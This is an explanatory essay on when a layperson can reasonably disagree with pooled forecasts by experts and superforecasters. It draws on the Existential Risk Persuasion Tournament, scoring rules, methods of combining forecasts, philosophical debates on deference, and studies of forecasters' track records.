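# When an ordinary person can reasonably disagree with a forecast by experts and superforecasters

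## What the question is and the terms it needs

Experts and skilled forecasters publish probabilities for many events that matter to people with no training in the subject, such as pandemics, wars, recessions, and the effects of a new technology. Someone who reads such a forecast may think the number is much too high or much too low. The question is whether that reader can reasonably hold a different number, and how different it can be. It belongs both to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and to the empirical study of forecasting, since researchers can check how often forecasters and the people who disagree with them turn out right.

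In 2023, Scott Alexander asked on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone is allowed to look at a carefully aggregated poll of the top experts and the forecasters with the best records, all well motivated, and say "yeah, okay, but I disagree". The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to make and judge predictions, had just released the results of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The question mattered to Alexander personally because his own probability of human extinction from AI was far above that of either group in the tournament.

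He usually accepts two excuses for disagreeing with experts. One is that an official body has bad incentives, which give its members reasons to say something other than the truth. The other is that the people involved are poor at statistics and prediction. Neither excuse seemed to apply to the XPT. Its participants had no ulterior motive that he could see, and many of them were chosen because they had predicted well in the past. The participants also faced a version of his question themselves. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and generalists argued for four months and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

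### Credences, experts and panels

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. In an example from *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025), someone who thinks a package is as likely to have arrived as not has a credence of 0.5 that it has arrived. People usually express credences in words instead of numbers, which can hide a disagreement or create a false one. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happened with the American plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something more likely.

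In this report, a domain expert is someone with training or published work in the subject of the forecast. For the XPT, two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, according to a passage that readers quote in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A superforecaster is a generalist with top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a series of tournaments run by the research wing of the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Mellers and colleagues explain that the team gave the name to the best 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year. Most of the questions used to measure their accuracy resolved within a year or two.

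Domain experts and superforecasters earn trust in different ways. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip distinguishes a status conception of expertise, on which an expert is anyone with public standing as an authority, from a reliability conception, on which an expert must have a record of being right. Outsiders can easily see status, but people with status can be misinformed. Reliability would justify trust almost automatically, except that a layperson can hardly check the record without already knowing the answers. Domain experts qualify mostly by something close to status, while superforecasters qualify by a record that somebody else has already scored. A layperson can therefore use that record without knowing the answers, but only for the sort of question on which the superforecasters built it.

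The panel forecast is a single number that combines a group's forecasts. It is usually the median, which has as many forecasts above it as below. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, whereas the mean is about 7%. The median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the panel forecast, but it also hides that someone on the panel gave that answer. A reader who disagrees with the panel forecast may therefore still agree with some of the panel's members.

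### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event, let *f* be the forecast probability and *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (*f* − *o*)², and a forecaster's score is the average penalty over all the questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

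Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave that a 40% chance. Assad stayed, so the penalty was (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Had he gone, it would have been (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice as large. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows this with worked examples. The two versions are easy to confuse. Mellers and colleagues write out Brier's two-part formula for the Assad case but print the halved results.

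The score has a property that matters for everything later. Suppose a person's real credence is *p* but the person reports *f*. The penalty that this person should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. Brier wanted a scheme that would give a weather forecaster no reason to announce anything except what he thought.

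Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibration is only part of accuracy, as one of Brier's examples shows. It rained on three of the ten occasions in the example. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones.

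Brier scores and plain percentages both do badly with very small probabilities. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 1% costs 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% costs 0.000001. The gap is next to nothing, yet one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. Log-odds spread such numbers out. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

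- 10% becomes ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.20
- 1% becomes ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60

A credence of 50% has log-odds of zero. The midpoint between the two values above is −3.40, which converts back to about 3.2%, whereas the ordinary average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%. So "meeting halfway" gives different results on different scales, and the difference grows as the probabilities shrink. Log-odds are also convenient for weighing evidence. By Bayes's rule, an observation that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds ln(10) ≈ 2.30 to the claim's log-odds, whatever their starting value.

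### Own estimate and final credence

A person's own estimate is the probability they reach from the evidence and arguments before considering what anyone else thinks. Forecasters often call it the inside view. Their final credence is the probability they hold after also considering other people's forecasts. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017), which argues that people should defer far more than they do, calls these credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered". In Lewis's example, Adam thinks it 80% likely that a tree is an oak. Beatrice, who is just as good a judge and has heard the same arguments, thinks it 40% likely. Adam can keep 80% as his own estimate while holding a final credence of 60%.

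Keeping two numbers, one's own estimate and one adjusted for other people's opinions, helps avoid double counting. Suppose Beatrice's own estimate is 40%, but she moves to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and reports only the 60%. Charlie looks at the tree and privately arrives at 40%. If he averages his 40% with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, he gets 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. The three judgements made from the evidence were 80%, 40% and 40%, which average about 53%. Lewis concludes that one's own estimate is usually the more helpful number to publish. Alexander considers a similar compromise, in which a person generally acts on the outside opinion but keeps the inside estimate intact so that nobody else counts the same opinions twice.

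Much apparent dissent from experts is therefore not real dissent. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, reaches his own conclusions about macroeconomics independently of the consensus and argues for them, but he holds that if economists like him became dictators, they should carry out the consensus policy. He disagrees with the consensus in his own estimate but more or less accepts it when he has to decide. Alexander's question is whether a person's final credence may still differ from the panel forecast after they have given that forecast due weight.

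### Whether two people disagree at all

A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, while a recommendation about what to do also depends on what people value and what each option would cost. Suppose a town's engineers estimate a 2% chance of a flood that would do $500 million of damage, which makes the expected loss $10 million. A resident who opposes a flood wall because it would cost $15 million, more than the expected loss, can fully accept the engineers' probability. So can a resident who wants the wall anyway because she cares more about the few people who might drown than about the money. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how the COVID-19 virus spreads but has no special expertise in weighing infections against loneliness or lost schooling. Experts who claim authority over both the forecast and the value judgments invite people to reject both, and a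 citizen who objects only to the advice may end up disputing the probability.

Two probabilities conflict only if they concern the same event, by the same date, under the same conditions. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Alexander points out that the Black Death may not qualify, because it killed about a fifth of the world's population over decades. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, so humanity would count as extinct even if a few thousand people survived on remote islands. Someone who gives a high probability to "disaster", defined more loosely, has not yet contradicted either forecast. Alexander compares the tournament's extinction figures with the philosopher Toby Ord's 16%, although Ord's number covers existential catastrophe, a wider category that includes a permanent collapse with many survivors.

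Comparing forecasts with different end dates can be just as misleading. If the yearly risk of an event is constant from 2026 onwards, a 5% chance by 2050 amounts to about a 15% chance by 2100, so two people who quote those figures may hold identical views. A conditional forecast and an unconditional one can also differ when the forecasters agree. Someone who thinks a technology is 30% likely to arrive, and that a disaster is 10% likely if it does and impossible otherwise, gives the disaster an overall probability of 3%. In the XPT, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% when the question added the condition that AI matching human abilities would exist by 2070.

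### What "reasonable" means

When a dissenter and the panel really do hold different final credences about the same event, the remaining difficulty is what "reasonable" means. It can mean that the dissenter's credence is more accurate in expectation than the panel's. This sense is closest to what Carr (2019) describes as accuracy-first epistemology, on which the norms of rational belief are the norms of pursuing accuracy effectively.

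Expected accuracy depends on whose credence is used to calculate it, and by the formula above, everyone expects their own credence to score best. Someone who believes 30% will calculate that adopting the panel's 3% would add 0.27², or about 0.07, to their expected error. Because the calculation would favour any number the person happened to believe, the comparison needs a standpoint outside the dispute. Lewis imagines an onlooker, Oliver, who knows what each side believes and how good each side is in general, but none of the arguments about the question. Oliver can ask which policy, applied to thousands of similar disputes, would produce the smallest error. In this sense, accuracy belongs to a way of forming credences, and a single credence is judged by the way it was formed.

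Philosophers often use "reasonable" in a weaker sense, to mean that a credence is permissible given the person's evidence. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can permit more than one credence. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, works with a version in which any credence within a certain range is permissible. If permissivists are right, a layperson and a panel can reach different credences from the same evidence without either making an error in reasoning. Lewis suspects that many who defend standing firm against equally good judges mean only that one is "within one's rights" to do so, and would not claim that it makes anyone more accurate.

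"Reasonable" can also describe conduct, meaning that a person formed and used a belief responsibly. Worsnip argues that people who try to interpret raw climate data without the necessary training make a procedural mistake, even if they reach the right answer. He also holds that distrust of experts requires evidence, and that a theory on which they are all biased is not enough by itself. A person can behave blamelessly and still form inaccurate beliefs, for example by deferring to an impressive authority who turns out to be a fraud. Conduct can also have benefits besides accuracy. For example, a society is slow to find the errors in a consensus that nobody challenges, though philosophers dispute whether such benefits could make any single belief more rational.

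Accuracy is the main standard from here on, because people consult forecasts to be less wrong about what will happen. Permissibility is too weak a standard, since a wide enough range of permissible credences would include those of the panel, the dissenter and the crank. Responsible conduct matters mainly where it makes accuracy more likely. A single result is not enough to judge someone's accuracy. If a dissenter says 30%, the panel says 3%, and the event does not happen, 30% may still have been the better estimate at the time.

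## Why a pooled expert forecast usually beats your own

A reader who wants to be accurate starts at a disadvantage when they disagree with a panel forecast. The panel has more people, they usually know more about the subject, and combining their answers cancels out some of their mistakes. Lewis concludes from this that, in nearly all cases, a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among their epistemic peers, who are equally likely to judge the matter well, and their epistemic superiors, who are more likely to. On this view, the person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer. Lewis's position is one of the strictest versions of what is called epistemic modesty.

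### Two people who judge equally well

Adam and Beatrice, who gave 80% and 40% for the oak tree, have heard the same arguments but weigh them differently. For example, Adam finds the shape of the leaves persuasive and Beatrice doesn't. Each may suspect the other of missing something, but since they are equally good judges, neither suspicion is more likely to be right. Lewis argues that the right credence on the same evidence can't depend on whether a person is Adam or Beatrice, so the two should hold the same one. Since neither has grounds for placing it closer to their own estimate, it should be 60%, the midpoint.

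The midpoint of Adam's and Beatrice's forecasts, 60%, gets a lower, and so better, Brier score than the two get on average. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, which average 0.20, while the midpoint scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the midpoint scores 0.36. The gain is 0.04 in both cases because it always equals the square of half the gap between the two forecasts. The midpoint doesn't necessarily beat the better of the two forecasters. If the tree is an oak, Adam does better alone. But someone who can't tell in advance which of two equally good judges is right will do better on average by using the midpoint than by picking either.

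Lewis argues that Adam doesn't throw away what he knows about leaves by accepting 60%, because his initial 80% already reflects everything he made of the tree. If Adam accepts 60% and then moves up to 70% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice and gives his own view three times the weight of Beatrice's.

The midpoint between two forecasts isn't always the best estimate, however. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two people must estimate the probability that two hidden coins both landed heads. One person learns that the first coin is heads, the other learns that the second is heads, and both say 50%. Once they hear each other's answers, both can raise their estimate to 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. They still end up with the same credence, as symmetry requires, but the correct value depends on the information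 behind their forecasts.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, describes a general theorem about such exchanges. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people can get close to agreement quickly by taking turns announcing their updated estimates. Real disputes often go differently. The two groups in the XPT argued for months without converging, so they must have started from different priors, reasoned imperfectly, or failed to learn what they could from the other side's opinion. The theorem doesn't show which group made the mistake, so a lasting disagreement gives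 the dissenter and the panel the same reason to worry.

### Many forecasters and the mistakes they share

Most readers of an expert forecast are not the experts' peers. Lewis compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial, so there is no point in splitting the difference between them. The comparison holds only if the experts are much more accurate on the question at hand. That is plausible for a question about nutrition or voting systems, but less obvious for one about an unprecedented event.

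Averaging a panel's forecasts also reduces error. We can think of each person's credence as a measurement of the credence an ideal judge would reach from the evidence. If these measurements scatter around that value with a standard deviation of σ, and their errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of σ/√*n*. Averaging ten forecasts therefore cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

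But forecasters read many of the same articles, learn from the same past cases and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the average then contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by *n*². Simplifying and taking the square root gives

typical error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

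| Number of forecasters | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.61σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.55σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.55σ |

As the panel grows, the term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks toward zero but ρ remains. If ρ is 0.3, a value used only for illustration, a hundred forecasters are together about as accurate as three independent ones, and adding another nine hundred would hardly help. If ρ were 1, the whole panel would be no better than one of its members. Worsnip reports an exchange between two philosophers about this limiting case. Alvin Goldman pointed out that a source that merely reflects another adds no evidence to it. Jennifer Lackey answered that real experts are never that dependent, because they check each other's work to some extent before passing it on.

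A panel can also be biased as a whole. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) presents a mathematical model of group judgement in which members' judgements may be correlated and may miss the truth on average. If every member's forecast is ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high, no matter how many people took part.

*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a way to correct for the information that everyone shares. The organiser asks each judge for a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of the others. If the forecasts average *f* and the guesses average *g*, the corrected estimate is 3*f* − 2*g*. Suppose the judges say 30% on average but expect their peers to say 25%. Their private information has apparently pulled them above what they take to be the common view, so the correction raises the estimate further, to 40%. The method is less suited to rare events because the formula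 can give a negative probability. For example, if the forecasts average 2% and the guesses 4%, it gives −2%.

Someone who wants to disagree with a large panel therefore needs a reason to think that its members made the same mistake, for example because they all relied on the same faulty data. Showing that some members were careless isn't enough, because pooling already removes most of the effect of individual carelessness. A dissenter who learned about the subject from the same books as the experts can also easily share their errors without knowing it, and may add others.

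### How the pooling rule changes the number

A panel's published number depends on the rule used to combine its members' answers. The three common rules give quite different results for the five answers used earlier to illustrate the median (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%), and they also respond differently when one member changes their mind.

| Panel | Median | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log-odds |
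|---|---|---|---|
| The original five answers | 1% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% in place of 30% | 1% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

The median stays the same in every row. The mean of the probabilities rises a lot when the most worried member becomes more worried, but it barely moves when the least worried member goes from one in a thousand to one in a million. The mean of the log-odds responds to both changes. The choice of method hardly matters for moderate probabilities. For example, forecasts of 60% and 80% give 70% when averaged as probabilities and 71% when averaged as log-odds.

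The best rule depends on why the forecasters differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If the reader thinks exactly one of them has the right model of the situation, and that each is equally likely to be the one, then by the laws of probability the reader's forecast should be the ordinary average, 5.5%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both experts are partly right and each has measured the strength of the evidence with some error. The median is useful when a few members may have answered carelessly. With the five answers above, a reader's forecast of 5% would be well above the panel's median but below its mean.

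None of these three rules can produce a forecast more extreme than every forecast on the panel, even though the evidence sometimes justifies one. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees one piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Both will forecast about 67%, which is also the correct pooled forecast if they saw the same piece of evidence. If they saw independent pieces, the odds should double twice, to 4 to 1, and the correct pooled forecast is 80%.

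Extremizing corrects for this. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) defines it as moving the average forecast closer to its nearest extreme, 0 or 1. One way is to multiply the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. In the example with two independent pieces of evidence, multiplying by 2 gives exactly 80%. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), extremizing has generally improved averages, but the average of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or no extremizing. Those forecasters know a lot and work in groups, so each already knows most of what the others know. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the same point about close collaborators in general and recommends heavy extremizing for forecasts from widely different sources.

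Extremizing needs special care when the probabilities are small. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns a panel forecast of 1% into 0.1%, which makes anyone who thought 1% was too low look even more wrong. But the correction assumes that the forecasters started near 50% and that their evidence moved them down. Suppose two forecasters start from a historical rate of 1% and each finds independent evidence that doubles the odds. Both say about 2%, and the correct combined forecast is about 4%. Extremizing towards zero would move it the wrong way. The pooled forecast should move further from the members' starting point, which may be far from 50% for a rare event.

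### How much of one's own judgement to keep

Philosophers disagree about how far anyone has to defer to others. On the equal weight view, each of two peers should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, as Lewis recommends to Adam and Beatrice. On steadfast views, a person who has weighed the evidence properly may keep their credence even though a peer disagrees. An entirely steadfast position is hard to believe. Lewis imagines someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put theirs out. If the opinions of peers never mattered, that person would have no reason even to reconsider the day.

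Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson's own reasons should count at all against an expert's judgement. Worsnip describes a "strong view", defended by Linda Zagzebski, Michael Huemer and others, that laypeople should set their own judgement aside and believe what the experts say. Zagzebski bases her version on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a preemptive reason, which replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. For a forecast, this would mean adopting the panel's 3% as one's own probability, whatever one thought before. Lackey objects that if a layperson may reject an expert's claim when it is obviously absurd, the layperson's own assessment must have counted for something all along. She thinks expert testimony is strong evidence to be weighed along with everything else. Worsnip finds the objection more convincing against a single expert than against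 a near-consensus, because an overwhelming majority of real experts will rarely say anything absurd, and science has often shown that absurd-sounding claims are true.

Defenders of replacement also have a practical argument. An ideal reasoner might give the experts most of the weight and keep a little for their own assessment, but real people tend to keep too much. Suppose a layperson's typical error is twice the panel's and their errors are independent. The layperson does best by giving their own estimate 20% of the weight, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the panel's alone. If they give it more than 40%, they do worse than if they had copied the panel. At equal weights, the typical error is about 12% larger than the panel's.

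If the layperson's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the panel's, the best weight on the layperson's own estimate falls to zero. If the errors are independent but the layperson's are ten times as large, the best weight is about 1%, as with the sundial and the clock. Lackey is right in principle, since even a fairly inaccurate opinion can improve the forecast if its errors are independent. But copying the panel loses little accuracy in these examples, and it protects people who overrate themselves. A layperson who wants to give their own estimate some weight has to show that their accuracy isn't too far below the panel's and that they aren't repeating its mistakes.

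Huemer, as Worsnip reports, thinks that when experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgement rather than decide for themselves. If people who have spent years on a question can't settle it, a layperson is even less likely to. Lewis makes a similar point about someone who studies macroeconomics for a few months and then sides confidently with one school. An onlooker who already knew that economists were divided would hardly change their mind on hearing that one more amateur had picked a side. With numerical forecasts, a reader can give each camp some weight and accept an intermediate credence, which is more definite than suspending judgement.

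### Whether consistency requires deference

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), his post on whether he could disagree with the XPT, Alexander considers a different kind of argument for deferring. He wishes that people who believe the moon landing was fake or that COVID vaccines don't work would trust experts over their own reasoning. It then seems hypocritical for him to trust his own reasoning when he is the one who disagrees. The hypocrisy is partly intellectual, because he would be recommending a method of forming beliefs without following it, and partly moral, because he would be asking others to give up their convictions while he kept his.

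The obvious reply is that vaccine research and forecasts of human extinction rest on different evidence. Researchers tested the COVID vaccines in large randomised trials and could observe within months who fell ill. Nobody can test a forecast about an unprecedented event late in this century that way. We may want a vaccine denier to defer to people who have good evidence on the question and a reliable way of interpreting it, rather than to experts on everything. Someone who applies that rule consistently can defer almost completely to the vaccine researchers but only to a limited extent to a panel on human extinction.

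A vaccine denier will also say that his case is different, perhaps because he believes the companies faked the trials. A dissenter therefore needs to point to a relevant difference that somebody with no stake in the dispute could check, such as whether the experts' earlier predictions came true or whether independent groups repeated the result. With that condition, the consistency argument allows people to disagree with experts sometimes, but it still requires them to accept the same tests they would apply to a crank, and to lower their confidence if they fail.

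After thinking about the tournament, Alexander compromised by lowering his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 33% to 20–25%, which he called the lowest number he could make himself believe. This was still far above the most he thought the tournament could justify, which was 5%, or perhaps 10% after allowing for events since 2022. The consistency argument can't show whether he moved far enough, because that depends on how reliable the panel was on this question and how good his own reasons were.

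### Objections to modesty as a general rule

Strong modesty appears to defeat itself, because a modest person should also be modest about how to handle disagreement. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his cleverer friends, seem to accept a view like his, so by his own rule it seems he should abandon it.

Lewis calls his answers incomplete. He suspects that many of his opponents defend only a right to stand firm, and he points out that many theories run into difficulties when applied to themselves. For example, someone who believes that all beliefs should have credences will struggle to say what credence to give that belief. Milder forms of modesty have the same problem. A person who gives some weight to disagreement finds that most people give it less, becomes slightly less accommodating, and must then reconsider the same disagreement by the new standard. Lewis finally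 recommends being modest about everything except modesty, an exception he concedes is inelegant.

The exception does look arbitrary, but the objection matters less for panel forecasts than for modesty in general. Adam and Beatrice gain from averaging because of arithmetic, no matter how few philosophers endorse it. Researchers can test whether panels predict better than individuals by scoring both.

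A more practical difficulty is that people must decide whom to defer to before they can defer. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether there will soon be explosives vastly more powerful than any yet known. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know to ask the physicists, this person had to see that the question was about atomic nuclei, which takes some understanding of the subject. People can also cheat by choosing experts who agree with what they already thought, since they can usually find some.

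Lewis replies that all knowledge starts from something unrefined. Scientists now learn most things from instruments, but people first had to trust their eyes to build them. A reader can likewise start with a rough idea of who knows what and correct it later. Some clues also require little knowledge of the subject, such as whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party decided after hearing both. In the wartime example, the American and German governments acted as though the physicists might be right, but ordinary people couldn't use that clue at the time because both governments kept their work secret. In other cases, a reader can work out what an answer depends on and defer on each part separately. Astronomers who dismissed space travel understood how much acceleration a rocket would need, but rocket engineers knew whether anyone could produce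 it. Modesty therefore requires some judgement, but it doesn't follow that people should trust their own judgement about the forecast itself, since judging a forecast is usually much harder than finding competent forecasters.

If everyone always deferred, nobody would discover anything. Another problem is that as more members of a panel copy each other, ρ in the formula for correlated errors approaches 1 and the panel loses the advantage that made it worth copying. Worsnip notes that, similarly, large majorities are more reliable than individuals only if the voters think independently to some degree. People can avoid both problems if they keep publishing their own estimates and use the pooled forecast only for their final credence.

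Lewis grants that this may be too much to ask of everyone, since a person who spends a lifetime on an unpopular theory may need to believe in it. He also accepts that modest people will be late to recognise a correct new idea, because they wait for their peers to accept it first. He thinks they make up for this by avoiding the wrong ideas, which are more numerous. In his experience, even the contrarians with the best reputations are wrong most of the time, though they are right more often than chance would predict. He gives no count of their successes and failures, so this is weaker evidence than a scored record would be.

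Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer on rationality, rejects modesty as a general rule because it makes people ignore evidence about themselves. As he describes it, a modest person notices that they are one of many people who think they reason better than average, and assumes they are only as reliable as those people usually are, disregarding whatever sets them apart. He argues that the same reasoning gives an absurd answer about dreams, because it ignores the plentiful evidence that a waking person has and a dreamer lacks. Dreamers often believe they are awake. If about a third of the people who believe they are awake are really asleep, then by this reasoning everyone should think there is a one-in-three chance that they are dreaming now. Yudkowsky concludes that people should use all the evidence they have about their own reliability, including evidence that a crank might falsely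 claim to have.

This defeats a rule that gives everyone's opinion equal weight, but Lewis gives more weight to people with better information and judgement and less to opinions that people have copied from each other. For example, he thinks there is only about a 10% chance that God exists, even though most people believe it. Yudkowsky does sometimes defer to others. He once spent about two months writing a lesson that a colleague had advised him not to write, and it failed. He had heard her objections and still thought he was more likely to be right, so he concluded from the failure that he was no better than she was at judging which of them to trust. Since then, he has been reluctant to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

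Both men therefore let a person's record affect how much that person's opinion counts, but they differ over what people may count in their own favour. Yudkowsky lets people rely on their own assessment of how well they reason, including the methods they have studied and practised. Lewis would count only what an impartial onlooker could also see, because people who are wrong usually think highly of their own reasoning too. Lewis's rule is better for accuracy. Good and bad forecasters are both often confident in their methods, so a record of scored predictions can distinguish them much better than their confidence does.

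## Checking the forecasters' record on this kind of question

Deferring to a panel makes people more accurate only if the panel is better at the question than they are. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone without training in a subject could find that out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have about whom to trust:

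- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other people's assessments of their competence, including degrees and similar credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments because these usually rest on technical claims that only specialists can check. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Agreement among experts adds little evidence if most of them took their view from the same source, because their errors are then correlated. Credentials mainly show that established members of the field approved of someone's training. Evidence that one expert is biased can lower a novice's trust in that expert, but it can't show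 that the other knows the answer.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Both he and Worsnip raise the problem of how a novice could check them, and Goldman's answer is to wait for the outcome. Only people with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster knows something about it.

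Checking a track record works especially well for forecasts, because a clear forecast has a date on which anybody can check it. But the novice needs to check many forecasts, since one good result may be luck, and often there is no record. Many experts never state probabilities, and Goldman notes that a juror can't research the witnesses' past performance. He thinks trust can spread from people with a proven record to those they train or vouch for. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices who try to choose between conflicting experts reliably end up with better-justified beliefs.

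### What the scored forecasts show

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known test of political experts after noticing in the 1980s that highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going. He collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of his questions had three possible answers, for example that something would rise, fall or stay about the same. As a group, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Specialists also did no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields.

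The result fits an older pattern in which simple statistical models often beat intuitive predictions, on matters ranging from graduate admissions to parole violations (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, 2015). But in Tetlock's study, undergraduates who had read short briefings on the questions did worse than the experts, so the study offers laypeople little reassurance.

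Igor Grossmann and colleagues found something similar for social scientists in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). They gave teams of researchers historical data on topics such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. The first round drew 86 teams, and a second round six months later drew 120. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical models such as one that projects the historical average forward. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic and based their forecasts on past data. The public's forecasts had the advantage of being pooled, so the comparison doesn't show that a single layperson can match a team of social scientists.

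Experts forecast COVID-19 better than the public did, but they still badly underestimated the pandemic. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 British laypeople in April 2020. Everyone made four predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the laypeople, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. But well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three of the four true figures, and the experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average.

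A reader who thought in April 2020 that the experts' numbers were too low would have been right, though a typical layperson's own numbers would have been even worse. Statistical models weren't always more accurate than human forecasters. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier comparisons of human forecasters and disease models. It reports that people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but that the combined models predicted deaths better in the two COVID-19 studies.

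Superforecasters have the strongest record. When a tournament picks out its top 2%, some of them will have been lucky, and their scores should fall back towards the average the next year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). The superforecasters stayed accurate for two further years, across hundreds of questions on many topics, so luck can't explain most of their accuracy. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the same paper found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

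The superforecasters' record came partly from individual talent and partly from how they worked. The Good Judgment Project put its best forecasters in teams with each other, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of these teams shared news and questioned their teammates more than other participants did. Mellers and colleagues also credit training in probability and better methods of combining forecasts for the project's success. A superforecaster who answers a survey alone in an afternoon may therefore not match that record.

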